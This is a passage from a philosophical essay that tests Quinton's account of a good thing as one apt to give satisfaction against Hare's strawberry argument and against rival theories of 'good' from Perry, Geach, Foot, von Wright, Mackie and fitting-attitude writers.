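The wine example is weaker against Quinton than against someone who identifies goodness with a taste. Quinton can agree that the two drinkers are not contradicting each other, because the same taste may satisfy one and disappoint the other. As Rønnow-Rasmussen points out, the manufactured taste is a property of the wine itself, so the example leaves open whether the rest of the meaning of "good wine" is a fact about someone's attitudes. Hare needs another argument to show that the rest is commendation.

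One point in Hare's favour is that people would need a way of commending things even if they had no word for it. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, which discusses a book by Hare's son, argues that social animals like us need an expression that conveys "if I were you, I would" across a huge range of subjects. Friends can then learn from one another's experience of hotels, cars and fruit without trying everything themselves, and "good" is the obvious word to use.

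### The argument in steps

Hare discusses strawberries on pages 85 and 86 of *The Language of Morals*. In Foster's summary, Hare starts from the fact that we sometimes want to say that a strawberry is good because it is sweet, juicy, firm, red, large and ripe. If those adjectives gave the meaning of "good strawberry", we would be saying that the strawberry has these qualities because it has them. That would describe the strawberry without commending it.

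A few pages later, Hare puts the argument in a general form that applies to any kind of thing. Rønnow-Rasmussen sets it out in steps and borrows from another critic, L. W. Sumner, a premise that Hare left unstated (step 3 below). If we let C stand for the features in the definition, the argument about strawberries is:

1. Suppose that "good strawberry" means "strawberry that is C".
2. Then "Strawberries that are C are good" means the same as "Strawberries that are C are C".
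3. Two sentences mean the same only if we can do with each of them whatever we can do with the other.
4. We cannot commend strawberries by saying that strawberries that are C are C.
5. So, if the definition were correct, we could not commend strawberries by saying that strawberries that are C are good.
6. But we do commend them by saying this.
7. So "good strawberry" does not mean "strawberry that is C".

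A grower who tells her apprentice that sweet, firm strawberries are good helps him decide which ones to pick, but telling him that sweet, firm strawberries are sweet and firm would not. Hare compares the second remark to "A puppy is a young dog", which may teach someone a word but does not encourage anyone to get a puppy.

A naturalist cannot answer Hare by adding fragrance to the list of features or removing redness from it, because C can stand for any description. Hare uses the same argument about pictures. If a critic defines "good picture" by certain features, he can still say that a picture has them, but he can no longer commend it for having them.

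Hare considered the strawberry argument a better version of Moore's open-question argument. Hare's conclusion is only about meaning, so it does not show that goodness differs from a capacity to satisfy. The argument is an objection to what Quinton said in 1973 about the words "a good car", but Quinton could accept all seven steps and still hold that satisfaction is the basis of all value.

### Satisfaction in place of sweetness

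*The Language of Morals* appeared two decades before Quinton's book on utilitarianism, so applying its argument to his definition is a reconstruction. If we replace C with "apt to give satisfaction in the long run", "Strawberries that satisfy in the long run are good" comes to mean "Strawberries that satisfy in the long run satisfy in the long run". To conclude that the definition fails, Hare must claim that:

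- "satisfies in the long run" is a purely descriptive phrase;
- people commend strawberries when they say that the ones that satisfy in the long run are good;
- nobody commends a strawberry merely by saying that it satisfies in the long run. Someone who is choosing a strawberry can sincerely agree that a particular one would satisfy him, and anyone else who wanted one, without thereby accepting that he ought to choose it.

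Quinton would have to grant the first claim if he wanted to remain a naturalist. Hare advises anyone setting out the facts before a decision to use words only in senses that have "definite tests (not themselves involving evaluation)". He says he uses "pleasure" in such a sense, but that people do not always do so. If "satisfying" meant "satisfying in a way worth having", it would fail his requirement, because a tasting panel would have to make a value judgement before it could settle whether a strawberry was satisfying. Hare also counts "probable" as a value-word, because "It is probable that it will rain" often means that there is good reason to think it will rain. This need not affect the one-in-ten chance of a stomach ache, which we can take as a statement of how often the fruit makes people ill.

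The third claim is the one Quinton would dispute. Hare's example of a clairvoyant might support it. The clairvoyant knows every effect of every action open to him but has no principles about which effects to choose. Suppose he knows exactly how much satisfaction each basket of strawberries would give to everyone. He still has to choose a basket. If he picks the most satisfying one for that reason, Hare would say that he has started to act on a principle of choosing what satisfies. He has to decide to adopt this principle, and he could not have found it among the facts he already knew.

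Hare also mentions people who think it wrong to leave an injustice in place even though doing so would produce the most pleasure. They can accept the facts about pleasure and still think that righting the injustice matters more. Such a case is harder to find with strawberries, but we can imagine a monk who takes the dullest one in the bowl as a penance. He agrees that the others would satisfy him but does not accept that he ought to choose one of them. Unfortunately for Hare, the monk would probably still say that he had left the good ones for other people, and Hare would have to treat this as an inverted-commas use of "good".

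A greengrocer who relies on his customer's wants can say, "If you want a strawberry that will satisfy you, take this one". Hare can accept that this hypothetical imperative can follow from the facts about the strawberry, but he denies that those facts alone entail "Take this one".

### Good because it is sweet

If two strawberries are exactly alike in taste, size, ripeness, history and effect on the people who eat them, it makes no sense to say that one is good and the other is not. Philosophers say that a strawberry's goodness supervenes on its other features, meaning that two strawberries cannot differ in goodness without differing in some other way.

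Hare thought that a strawberry's goodness depends on its other features, but he wrote that "this relation is not one of entailment". The dependence could otherwise tempt us back to naturalism, the view that being good just consists in having those features. Hare contrasted "good" with "rectangular", which means having straight sides and angles of ninety degrees. Two figures with the same sides and angles cannot differ in being rectangular, because a description of the sides and angles entails that the figure is a rectangle.

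He could explain the relation by what happens when we choose for a reason. When the clairvoyant says that certain effects made him decide, he has begun to act on the principle that such effects are to be chosen. Commending something for a reason works similarly. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3.3, "Ideals"* gives the example that in commending a knife for its sharpness, I decide to endorse the principle that knives are good when they are sharp. A person who calls a strawberry good because of its sweetness and other features must therefore commend any other strawberry exactly like it, or abandon his principle. His neighbour, who likes sharp fruit, can adopt a different principle without misusing the word "good", but he must apply it consistently too.

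Hare can therefore say that a strawberry is good because it is sweet, and mean that he commends it for its sweetness. The "because" is useful only if "good" and "sweet" differ in meaning.

In *Moral Philosophy* (1978), a dialogue with the broadcaster Bryan Magee, Hare gives an example of what facts can establish. From the facts that Jack did exactly what Bill did and that their characters and circumstances were identical, we can conclude that if you ought to put Bill in prison, you ought to put Jack in prison too. Likewise, from the fact that two strawberries are exactly alike, we could conclude that if one is good, the other is too. Both conclusions contain an "if". Hare denies that facts alone can establish a substantial value judgement that contains no "if", such as "This strawberry is good".

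Supervenience is awkward for Moore. If goodness is a separate quality, it is hard to see why two identical strawberries could not differ in goodness. Hare complained that a view like Moore's "leaves the relation between descriptive and moral properties looking queer". Quinton's account avoids this difficulty, because two strawberries that are alike in every way must have the same capacity to satisfy people in the same conditions. So supervenience gives us a reason to prefer either Hare's account or Quinton's to Moore's, but it does not help us choose between them.

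### Hare's later versions

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare described naturalists as thinking that the rules for applying a value-word to things completely determine its meaning. He agreed that such rules exist and contribute to the meaning, and objected only to the word "completely". That year he also began to call his target "descriptivism", a broader name that covers Moore as well as the naturalists. The change makes sense, because the strawberry argument works just as well if C is a non-natural quality. Saying that strawberries with such a quality have it does not commend them either.

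Hare told Magee that facts and values are separate, but that we cannot decide questions of value without facts, since "it is really the consequences you are choosing between". In Magee's hypothetical example, scientists find that some groups of people are born less intelligent than others. One person might conclude that society should spend less on educating these groups, another that it should spend more. Hare thought we would need to know a great deal about the effects of each policy to choose between them, but that this knowledge would not settle the choice.

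In *Moral Thinking*, Hare warned that if people came to treat moral judgements as descriptions, they could say, "Yes, I know it would be wrong: so what?" He had also argued that value judgements guide action, so they must entail imperatives and therefore cannot follow from facts. By 1987 he had stopped using this argument. He still thought it valid, but his opponents simply denied that moral judgements entail imperatives. He replied that they do when we use them prescriptively, which he called a tautology. This leaves open how often we use them that way.

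Hare's views about what we ought to do, meanwhile, moved closer to Quinton's. In *Freedom and Reason*, he imagines that A owes B money, B owes C money, and the law lets creditors have their debtors imprisoned. B may decide to put A in prison. But if he says that he *ought* to, he must accept that C ought to do the same to him, and he is unlikely to want that. At this stage Hare admitted that the argument would not move a fanatic who cared so much about punishing debtors that he was willing to go to prison himself. In *Moral Thinking* he tried to deal with the fanatic by requiring each of us to give other people's preferences the weight we would give them if they were our own. The result is a form of utilitarianism that aims to fulfil people's preferences, whereas older forms aimed at happiness.

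Hare also conceded a point to Philippa Foot, an Oxford philosopher who argued that we cannot simply decide which criteria to use in moral judgements. According to Moral Apologetics, he agreed that we call things good because they are relevant to ends that people sometimes call "fundamental human needs". Quinton could have said much the same about why we prize sweet strawberries. For Hare, though, this explains why people have their criteria, and someone who knew all about human needs would still have to decide whether to commend a strawberry for meeting them.

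## Other ways to explain what a good strawberry is

Many philosophers agreed with neither Quinton nor Hare. Some thought, like Quinton, that a strawberry is good because of its effect on people, but they had a different effect in mind. Others thought we should first ask what kind of thing a strawberry is, or what someone wants it for.

### Wanting, enjoying and fulfilling

The simplest of these views is that a thing has value when somebody takes an interest in it, whatever that interest is. The American philosopher R. B. Perry sets it out in *The Definition of Value in Terms of Interest*, the opening chapter of *Realms of Value*, which grew out of lectures he gave in Glasgow between 1946 and 1948. By "interest" he means being for or against something, as when we like, want, hope for or love it, or the opposite. He does not mean attention or selfishness. A nurse's interest in her patient's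 recovery counts as much as her interest in her wages. More exactly, a thing is an object of interest when expecting it leads someone to act to bring it about or prevent it. So a strawberry has value if someone walks to the end of the garden to get it.

Quinton's account gives different verdicts from Perry's. When a child longs for a large unripe strawberry, Quinton would say that the child is wrong about its value, but for Perry the longing gives the strawberry value, at least until the child bites into it. Quinton can call the strawberry that rots in the field good, but on Perry's definition it seems to have no value, unless somebody's general liking for strawberries counts as an interest in that one.

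Perry proposed a definition of "value" rather than reporting what people already mean by it. He thought they mean too many different things, so a philosopher has to choose a meaning or create one. The choice is not arbitrary, since nobody would listen to someone who defined "value" as a purple cow. A good definition has to be clear and consistent, stay reasonably close to ordinary usage, and help us describe human life. Moore's appeal to what competent speakers find obvious has little force against such a proposal. But Quinton wanted to say what people already mean when they call something a good car, and we cannot learn that from Perry's method.

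Perry also thought the emotivists were wrong to infer that "good" has no descriptive meaning just because it has no single one. Most words that express attitudes also describe. If someone calls a man a "red", he may get angry or reply that he believes in capitalism. Usually he does both, because the speaker has insulted him and made a claim about his politics.

C. I. Lewis came closest to Quinton. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), he held that only experiences are good in themselves, and that an object's value is its potential to give people satisfying experiences. A strawberry is therefore just as good if nobody eats it. Calling it good is a prediction that people could test by eating it. The main difference is that Lewis always treats satisfaction as something a person feels, whereas Quinton sometimes calls people satisfied when they have merely got what they wanted. Lewis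 also thought that facts could settle what is valuable but not, by themselves, what is right or just.

Blanshard thought that satisfaction was necessary but not enough. In *Human Nature and Goodness* he agrees that only experiences are directly good, but says that a good experience both fulfils an impulse or need and gives satisfaction in doing so. Fulfilment and satisfaction can vary independently, and we measure both against an ideal life that would fulfil and satisfy us completely. On this view, eating a strawberry is good because it fulfils our desire for food and for sweet things, and because we enjoy it.

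People who think all value lies in satisfaction often argue that if we take the satisfaction away, the good disappears. For example, a boy who gets nothing from music finds no good in it. Blanshard replies that a plant dies without water, but nobody concludes that water alone makes it grow. This shows that the argument is invalid, though satisfaction alone might still be enough to make something good.

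Blanshard has a better argument in *Thought and Desire*. A mathematician working on a problem wants the solution, and if he feels satisfied at the end, it is because he has found it. Blanshard compares the feeling to an off-stage chorus applauding the end of a play. If a drug gave him the same feeling without the solution, the mathematician would lack half of what makes solving the problem good. Quinton could accept that the mathematician wants the solution, since he too thought it was nonsense to want pleasure apart from the things that give it. But he could add that the solution is valuable because of the satisfaction it gives the mathematician and anyone else who uses it. The disagreement hardly matters for strawberries, because it is hard to fulfil a desire to taste a ripe strawberry without enjoying the taste.

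### Good of its kind

J. O. Urmson, another Oxford philosopher, treated "good" as a grading label in *On Grading* (1950), like the labels growers put on boxes of apples. A packer who puts a strawberry in the top grade follows criteria that the trade accepts, and anyone who knows the criteria can check her work. But grading a strawberry is different from describing it, because a visitor could see that one strawberry was larger and redder than another without knowing that this put it in a higher grade. On this view, a strawberry is good if it meets the accepted criteria, which need not mention satisfaction. Quinton could say that the trade adopted those criteria because customers enjoy the fruit that meets them.

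In *Good and Evil* (1956), Peter Geach points out that "This is a red book" splits into "This is a book" and "This is red", but that "This is a big flea" does not split in the same way. If it did, a big flea would be a big animal, since fleas are animals. Geach calls adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "big" attributive, and he argues that "good" is always attributive. Suppose I can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together we know that it is a red car. We could not learn in the same way that it is a good car, because we do not know what being good would amount to until we know what the thing is.

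Knowles (2022) notes in *Geach's “Good” and “Bad”, Attributive After All* that Hare agreed that "good" is attributive. But Hare thought that because the criteria for goodness vary from one kind of thing to another, the constant meaning of "good" must be to commend. Geach called this argument a fallacy and compared "good" to "the square of". Squaring 2 doubles it, but squaring 3 triples it, so we cannot square every number by multiplying it by the same amount. Yet "the square of" has one meaning. Similarly, "good" could have one meaning if it stood for a rule that takes us from a kind of thing to the features that make such things good. For knives, the rule might give sharpness, and for strawberries, sweetness and ripeness. "Good" would then describe things, although no single description would fit all good things.

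Geach gave examples of "good" describing without commending. I can call a man a good burglar without recommending him to anyone, and a person who understands cricket but does not care about it can explain what a good batting wicket is. Geach did think that "good" is closely connected with choice, in that people who want a thing of some kind normally choose one they think good, other things being equal. This is more than a rough generalisation, as is the fact that most moves in chess are legal. We could not coherently imagine a world where most chess moves were illegal, or a people who, whenever they wanted strawberries, picked the ones they thought bad. If Geach is right, "good" can guide choice without entailing a command.

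According to Burgess-Jackson's *R. M. Hare An Annotated Bibliography*, Hare replied in 1957 that Geach's theory works for functional words such as "hygrometer", which name things by their purpose, but fails for others, such as "sunset". We can know exactly what a sunset is without having any idea which sunsets are good. Hare also denied that "man" is a functional word, an issue that mattered more to both of them. Geach, like Aristotle, hoped to derive what a good human being is from what a human being is.

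"Strawberry" does not clearly belong on either side of Hare's division. We can know which plant strawberries grow on without knowing whether sweet ones are better than sour ones. If we think of strawberries as food that people eat for pleasure, they have a function, and a good strawberry performs it well. But then whether a strawberry is good depends on what people enjoy, as it does on Quinton's account. Geach thought that once we know what an A is, what counts as a good A does not depend on people's tastes. This is plausible for stomachs but hard to believe for strawberries.

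Geach's thesis could cause trouble for Quinton when he judges outcomes. Geach held that it makes no sense to ask whether an event is simply good or bad. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but the word "event" is too empty to supply a standard. As *Is anything just plain good?* (2015) explains, Geach and Judith Jarvis Thomson concluded that consequentialism, which judges acts by how good their results are, cannot even be stated. When Quinton calls a car good, the noun "car" supplies the standard, but when he adds up everyone's satisfaction to decide which outcome is best, he seems to be using "good" in the way Geach rejected.

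The usual reply is that Geach's tests show how we commonly use "good" but do not rule out another use. Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'*, gives the example that someone might think a nuclear missile evil although it is an excellent missile. Someone who says this means that the missile is a bad thing, not that it is inaccurate or likely to break down, and we understand him. Quinton could explain the remark as a claim about how such missiles affect people's satisfaction in the long run.

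In *Goodness and choice*, Philippa Foot (1969) questions whether choice is as important as Hare thought. She explains that philosophers were attracted to a link between goodness and choosing because it seems to distinguish "good" from words like "yellow" without mysterious properties, to explain why value judgements influence action, and to give the word one meaning across very different things. But she asks whether a man could ever call certain things good merely because he was ready to choose them.

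A man might always pick strawberries with an odd number of seeds and call them the good ones, though he can give no reason for picking them. Hare could say that the man has adopted an eccentric standard and is commending strawberries by it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, Foot held that public criteria govern the use of moral words and that individual speakers cannot change these criteria by stipulation. If the same is true of "good strawberry", picking odd-seeded strawberries consistently does not make the man right to call them good.

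Foot explains in the interview *The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve 2009) how she came to doubt the division between describing and evaluating. She once told her colleague Elizabeth Anscombe that a sentence had a mixture of descriptive and evaluative meaning. Anscombe replied, "Of what? What?" and Foot realised she did not have to accept the distinction. She also had a moral reason for wanting to reject it. After news of the concentration camps reached Oxford in 1945, she could not believe that someone who told a Nazi "we are right, and you are wrong" was only expressing an attitude.

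In later work, Foot argued that we judge living things by the way of life of their species. We first describe how members of the species grow, feed, defend themselves and reproduce, and then count an individual as defective if it lacks something it needs to do these things. A peacock with a dull tail is defective because he needs bright colours to attract a mate. A blue tit without the blue patch on its tail is merely unusual, since the patch, as far as Foot knew, does nothing for the bird.

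We could judge strawberry plants in the same way. Their fruit attracts animals, which eat it and spread the seeds, so a plant whose fruit never ripens is defective even if nobody minds. Suppose a breeder produces a variety that people enjoy eating more than any wild strawberry, but whose seeds cannot sprout. It would be very good on Quinton's account, though a failure by the standards of its species. Both judgements could be true, but a customer who asks a greengrocer for good strawberries is not asking for seeds that can sprout.

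### The taste of a good apple

The philosopher G. H. von Wright, whose list of values Quinton had compared with his own, thought it a mistake to look for one thing that all good apples have in common. In *The Hedonic Good* he observes that an apple may be good because it is nourishing, easy to grow, suitable for storing or for jam, free from disease, or pleasant to taste. Only the last of these uses of "good" means, roughly, that the apple produces pleasant taste sensations or tends to. In that case the taste is good in the primary sense, and the apple is good only because it causes the taste. A person may also be able to say which parts of the taste make it good, such as a certain juiciness or sourness.

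This is very like Quinton's account, but von Wright applies it to only one kind of goodness. He explains goodness as a tool or material differently, and in *Instrumental and Technical Goodness* he gives the example of a man carving meat. The man says that one knife is better than another because it is sharper. He wants smooth slices and believes that a sharper knife will cut more smoothly. That belief is about cause and effect, and it may be false. But given what he wants, it follows logically that the knife that cuts more smoothly is better for him. So his judgement is true or false, even though it depends on his purpose. If he preferred a knife only because it had belonged to his grandfather, he would be expressing a liking, not judging how well the knife served its purpose.

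Similarly, a cook who wants her jam to set firmly may say that slightly under-ripe strawberries are better, and she is right if they make it set more firmly. Quinton would call this derivative value, since nobody would make jam if nobody enjoyed it. Von Wright could agree that people make jam because they enjoy it and still say that the cook's judgement is about how well the jam sets.

Von Wright also distinguishes the pleasantness of a sensation from the pleasure of getting what we want, which we can feel even if the thing itself is not pleasant. Quinton's word "satisfaction" covers both. Someone who has wanted a strawberry all winter may feel the second pleasure when he gets one that tastes of nothing, but it is not a good strawberry by von Wright's test of taste.

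Von Wright's most serious challenge to Quinton concerns the word "pleasant". Moore and many others had assumed that pleasantness was a natural attribute, which von Wright thought was a bad mistake. When we eat a strawberry we taste its sweetness, but we do not taste its pleasantness as a further flavour. To call the taste pleasant is already to evaluate it, and in this use "pleasant" means "good". If he is right, people who explain a good strawberry as one with a pleasant taste have moved the value from the fruit to the taste without explaining it in terms of fact. The best reply for a naturalist is to talk about liking instead. Von Wright accepts that it is true or false that a particular man likes the apple he is eating, or that most people would like it if they tried it, and Quinton needs facts of this kind.

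### Answering to requirements

The American philosopher Paul Ziff looked for a single meaning to cover all these cases. In *Semantic Analysis* (1960) he concluded that "good" means answering to certain interests, and that we learn which ones from the rest of the sentence or the situation. The review article *Ziff's Semantic Analysis* explains that he studied meaning by looking for regular connections between what people say and the situations in which they say it, although he knew these connections had exceptions. Pigden quotes a similar definition from Mackie, that a good thing is "such as to satisfy the requirements in question". At a greengrocer's, the requirements for a strawberry probably concern its taste. At a jam factory they concern how well it sets, and for a painter arranging a still life they concern its colour and shape.

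Mackie disagreed with Quinton, even though he used the word "satisfy". A bolt can satisfy an engineer's specification without pleasing anyone. Similarly, the rules of a village show might still require strawberries to be perfectly conical, even though everyone, including the judge, stopped caring about this years ago. A perfectly conical strawberry would satisfy the requirements in question, so for Mackie it would be a good show strawberry. Quinton would have to say that it is not really good, or that the judge is using "good" in Hare's inverted-commas sense.

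Pigden answers Geach with a similar definition, in which a good X is or does what Xs are supposed or required to be or do, to a high or satisfactory degree. A financier may call a counter-revolution a good thing because it meets his requirements. Here "good" means much the same as in "good knife", although "thing" tells us almost nothing about the standard. When actual people have the requirements, whether something meets them is a matter of fact. But when Moore says that pleasure is good, he means that it ought to exist, whether or not anyone requires it. Pigden, like Mackie, thinks we can understand this idea but that nothing in the world corresponds to it.

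These definitions work best when everyone knows what the requirements are. They work less well when a cook tells lovers of large strawberries that small ones are better. Ziff and Mackie can say that the cook has different requirements in mind, but Hare would reply that in proposing those requirements, the cook is already commending something.

*The Semantics of Good and Right as Gradable Adjectives* (2020) draws on linguistics to argue that "good", like "tall", is an adjective that applies in degrees, and that such adjectives do not name properties. When we call a jockey tall, we compare his height with a standard for jockeys, and the same man might be short for a basketball player. If "good" works like this, both Moore and Quinton may have been wrong to look for a property that the word names. But when we call someone tall we are comparing heights, and we still need to know what we are comparing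 when we call a strawberry good. Quinton could answer that we are comparing how much satisfaction strawberries can give.

### What merits satisfaction

The visitor to the town of watery strawberries could also ask whether the strawberries deserve the townspeople's enjoyment. On the fitting-attitude view, this is the same as asking whether the strawberries are good, because a good thing is one that it is fitting to favour, for instance by wanting, admiring or enjoying it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, trace the view to the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1889 that the good is what is worthy of love. The English philosopher A. C. Ewing developed it in the 1940s. He thought that different attitudes fit different things, so we might admire a brave person but enjoy a strawberry.

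W. D. Ross objected that the definition was circular. To admire something, he said, is partly to think that it is good, so we cannot explain goodness as being worthy of admiration. Ewing replied that we admire things for their ordinary features and need not first judge them good. His reply is easy to accept for strawberries, since a baby can enjoy one without thinking about its value. The definition would also be circular if "fitting" meant "good to have". Ewing avoided this by saying that a fitting attitude is one we ought to have, and later that it is one the object gives us reason to have. On this view, a strawberry's sweetness is a reason to enjoy it, and being good consists in giving us such reasons.

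On this view, value judgements guide choice because to call a strawberry good is to say that there is reason to favour it. Hare could welcome the link between value and choice, but he would doubt that a purely factual judgement could provide it. A naturalist would have to show that facts about reasons are ordinary facts. Quinton comes close to the view when he says that a person's good is what it would be rational for him to want. In 1971 the American political philosopher John Rawls similarly defined a good X as one that has, to a higher degree than the average X, the properties that it is rational to want in an X, given what Xs are for.

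The main difficulty for the fitting-attitude view is that we can have reasons to favour things that are not good. Suppose a host serves watery strawberries and will be hurt unless you really enjoy them. That gives you a strong reason to enjoy them, but it does not make them better strawberries. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason, and defenders of the view have to exclude it without relying on a prior idea of what is good.

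One suggestion, based on a distinction of Parfit's, is to count only reasons that come from the object, not from the benefits of having the attitude. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this helps little. They propose instead that a reason of the right kind must both justify the attitude and be what the person favours the thing for; for example, you can enjoy a strawberry for its sweetness, but hardly for its owner's touchiness. They then found special cases in which this proposal also seems to fail, and were unsure whether the problem has a solution.

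Quinton does not need to solve this problem, because he asks what a strawberry can do for people who want one, and the host's feelings do not change that. He can also explain much of what the visitor has in mind. If the townspeople tried better strawberries, they would probably enjoy them more and lose interest in the watery ones. "They don't deserve it" could then mean that other strawberries would satisfy the townspeople more.

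A different example is harder for Quinton. Suppose growers discover a harmless additive that leaves people contented for the rest of the day, whatever the fruit tastes like. Watery strawberries with the additive would give more satisfaction in the long run than sweet ones without it, but many people would still deny that they were good strawberries. A defender of the fitting-attitude view can say that they cause contentment without meriting it. Quinton could try to exclude the additive from the conditions for testing a strawberry, as he would exclude testers who cannot taste. But sugar also pleases us through its effects on the body, so he would have to explain why its effects count and the additive's do not, without saying that we have better reason to enjoy sweetness.

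## Does the strawberry argument defeat the satisfaction account?

Hare argued that if "good strawberry" meant "strawberry with features C", then in calling such a strawberry good we would only be saying that it has those features, and could not commend it for having them. Quinton answered the general case against naturalism in *The Nature of Things* and summarizes his answer in one sentence of *Utilitarian Ethics*. He says that if a thing's pleasantness is "an intrinsic, non-contingent reason for pursuing it", then utilitarians can explain why moral judgements guide action, and can do so better than anyone else. He does not mention strawberries there, so using this idea against Hare's argument is a reconstruction, as are the other replies open to him.

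Quinton accepts more of his opponents' case than we might expect. He describes them as starting from the fact that moral judgements give us sufficient reasons to act, without any further assumption about our wants, tastes or purposes. Most facts give us reasons only with such an assumption. The size of a strawberry, for example, is a reason to pick it only for people who want large ones. In his lecture, Quinton makes a similar complaint about Kant's view that pure reason can move us to do our duty, asking how it could do so any more than the knowledge that twenty-seven is three cubed. But he thinks pleasantness is an exception. If I hear that I would enjoy a strawberry, I do not also need to find out whether I like enjoying things. If he is right, at least one sort of fact guides choice without a further assumption about our wants, and Quinton thinks we state this sort of fact when we call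 something good.

### Why sweetness is one of the criteria

Hare's example works well against a grower who says that "good strawberry" just means "sweet, juicy, firm, red, large and ripe strawberry". But we can ask her why these features are on her list and an even number of seeds is not. She will probably answer that people enjoy strawberries that have them. Kovesi (1978), in *Against the Ritual of "Is" and "Ought"*, thinks evaluation is no more mysterious than this. People have purposes and look for things that serve them, and a caveman who needed to cut something found that some objects did it better than others.

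Satisfaction therefore explains why the grower has her list, and is not one more item on it. Hare began with the remark that a strawberry is good because it is sweet. That remark is empty if "good" means "sweet and so on", but if "good" means "apt to satisfy", it becomes the causal claim "This strawberry will satisfy because it is sweet". This claim could be false, since people might really be enjoying the firmness, and it could help someone choose. So Hare cannot use his original sentence against Quinton, and needs one in which somebody calls a strawberry good because it satisfies.

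Hare thought his argument improved on Moore's open question, so we can test Quinton's definition by asking, "This strawberry gives lasting satisfaction, but is it a good one?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* discusses a similar question about human welfare and contrasts it with asking whether an unmarried man is a bachelor. The strawberry question does not sound as silly as that. But people who ask it may just be wondering whether the strawberry would satisfy anyone else, or whether they would lose interest in it once they had tasted a better one. Quinton's definition covers both doubts. If we spell it out, the question becomes, "This strawberry would satisfy anyone who wanted one, as fully as any strawberry could and with no bad effects later, but is it a good one?" Someone who still asks this needs to explain why.

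A harmless additive that left people contented all day would be a counterexample to the satisfaction account, because it would make watery strawberries satisfying without making them good. Quinton could reply with his view that people always take pleasure in something they are experiencing. A woman who has swallowed the additive enjoys her afternoon, not the strawberry. But this reply also stops a stomach ache from counting against a strawberry, since a person with a stomach ache is not disliking the strawberry's taste. Quinton would have to say that a delicious strawberry that makes us ill is a good strawberry but is not good for us. This is natural and fits his texts, because he considers the totality of consequences only when he discusses what is good for a person. But it means that "in the long run" is no longer part of the meaning of "good strawberry".

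### The greengrocer and the monk

A greengrocer who says "You'll enjoy these" recommends his strawberries as clearly as one who says "These are good". Foster points out that we often commend things by describing them, as when we say that a strawberry is sweet and juicy or that an action relieved suffering. Quinton similarly argues that when an estate agent calls a house desirable, or a doctor says that it is desirable for a patient to spend the winter somewhere warmer, they mean that it would be to somebody's advantage. The doctor's remark guides the patient because he wants to be well. If descriptions can commend in this way, "good" does not need a separate commending meaning. Like "You'll enjoy these", it commends strawberries because nearly everyone who buys them wants to enjoy them.

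Hare would answer that this makes commending depend on what the hearer happens to want. As Rønnow-Rasmussen explains, Hare thought it a tautology that we cannot sincerely accept a command addressed to us without carrying it out when the time comes, if we are able to. He also explained having a desire as assenting to an imperative. So accepting a commendation means acquiring a desire, whereas accepting a description means acquiring a belief. The monk who takes the dullest strawberry as a penance has the belief without the desire.

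Quinton cannot answer the monk example by appealing to the link he sees between desire and pleasure. He calls expected pleasure "a logical shadow cast by desire", meaning that we cannot want a thing without expecting it to please us. This shows at most that people who want a strawberry expect to enjoy it. Quinton needs the converse, that people who expect to enjoy a strawberry want it.

Quinton's claim about reasons withstands the objection better, because a reason can be outweighed and still be a reason. The monk's penance makes most sense if he sees some good in the sweet strawberry. If its pleasantness counted for nothing, leaving it in the bowl would hardly be a sacrifice. So he can agree with Quinton that he has a reason to take it, but think he has a better reason not to.

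Hare needs a stricter ascetic, one who knows exactly what enjoyment is but thinks it no reason at all for doing anything. Such a man may be unwise, but he does not seem to misunderstand the word "enjoyment". If Quinton insists that he does, because anyone who understands what satisfaction is must see it as a reason, then "satisfying" begins to look like a value-word, as von Wright thought "pleasant" was. A tasting panel could not then call a strawberry satisfying without making a value judgement. But if "satisfying" refers only to something the panel can record, the ascetic can accept its report and still see no reason to act. This is the most serious difficulty that Hare's argument raises for the satisfaction account.

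Quinton might say instead that the ascetic understands the word but is wrong about reasons. But in *Utilitarian Ethics* he explains only how a desire can be irrational. A desire, considered apart from our other desires, is irrational if we falsely believe that getting its object will satisfy us. The ascetic has no false beliefs about what would satisfy him. He is indifferent to something he knows he would enjoy, and Quinton would need a further argument to show that this indifference is irrational.

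Hare's account has its own difficulty, because he defines value judgements as guiding choice. Kovesi quotes Hare's admission that, in defining them by whether the speaker accepts a command, he was not "claiming to prove anything substantial" about how we use language. The monk still calls the strawberries he left good, and the stricter ascetic might well do the same. By Hare's definition neither is making a value judgement, yet both seem to mean the same thing by "good strawberry" as the greengrocer does.

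### Doing things with words

Hare's argument assumes that two sentences have the same meaning only if we can do the same things with both. Foster shows that this would rule out definitions that Hare himself accepts. Hare agreed that "rectangular" means having straight sides and angles of ninety degrees. A geometry teacher might tell her class that a figure is rectangular because it has straight sides and angles of ninety degrees. If we replace "rectangular" with its definition, she is telling them that the figure has these features because it has them, and they learn nothing. By Hare's reasoning, the definition must therefore be wrong.

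Foster also observes that the second "C" in "Strawberries that are C are C" may fail to commend only because of the kind of sentence it is in. "Good strawberries are good" does not commend anything either, but nobody concludes that we cannot use "good" to commend things.

Hare could reply that explaining a word differs from giving advice. The geometry teacher is explaining "rectangular", just as someone who says that a puppy is a young dog is explaining "puppy", but a grower who says that sweet strawberries are good is giving advice about strawberries. This distinction is fair and saves the argument about sweetness. But "Strawberries that people will enjoy and not regret are good strawberries" sounds much closer to the remark about puppies. It would be advice mainly in unusual circumstances, for instance if we said it to a judge at a village show who kept giving the prize to the largest fruit.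 Hare's argument needs the premise that we commend strawberries when we say that those with a certain property are good, which is obvious when the property is sweetness but doubtful when it is the capacity to give satisfaction.

In the 1960s Peter Geach and the American philosopher John Searle attacked Hare's own account of what "good" means. They agreed that people commend strawberries by calling them good, but denied that this explains the meaning of the word. Ring, in *Meaning and Deeds*, sets out their objection. One of Searle's examples is "If this is good, then we ought to buy it". A shopper who says this has not commended anything, and she may be about to discover that the strawberries are mouldy. Yet "good" must mean the same here as in "This is good", or else we could not argue as follows:

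1. If these strawberries are good, we ought to buy them.
2. These strawberries are good.
3. So we ought to buy them.

If "good" changed its meaning between the two premises, the conclusion would not follow, just as a remark about a bank that lends money implies nothing about a river bank. Searle also showed that "I commend this" is a poor substitute for "This is good"; for example, "This used to be good" does not mean "I used to commend this". Quinton's definition avoids the change in meaning, because "These strawberries would satisfy people who want some" means the same whether we assert it, suppose it or ask about it.

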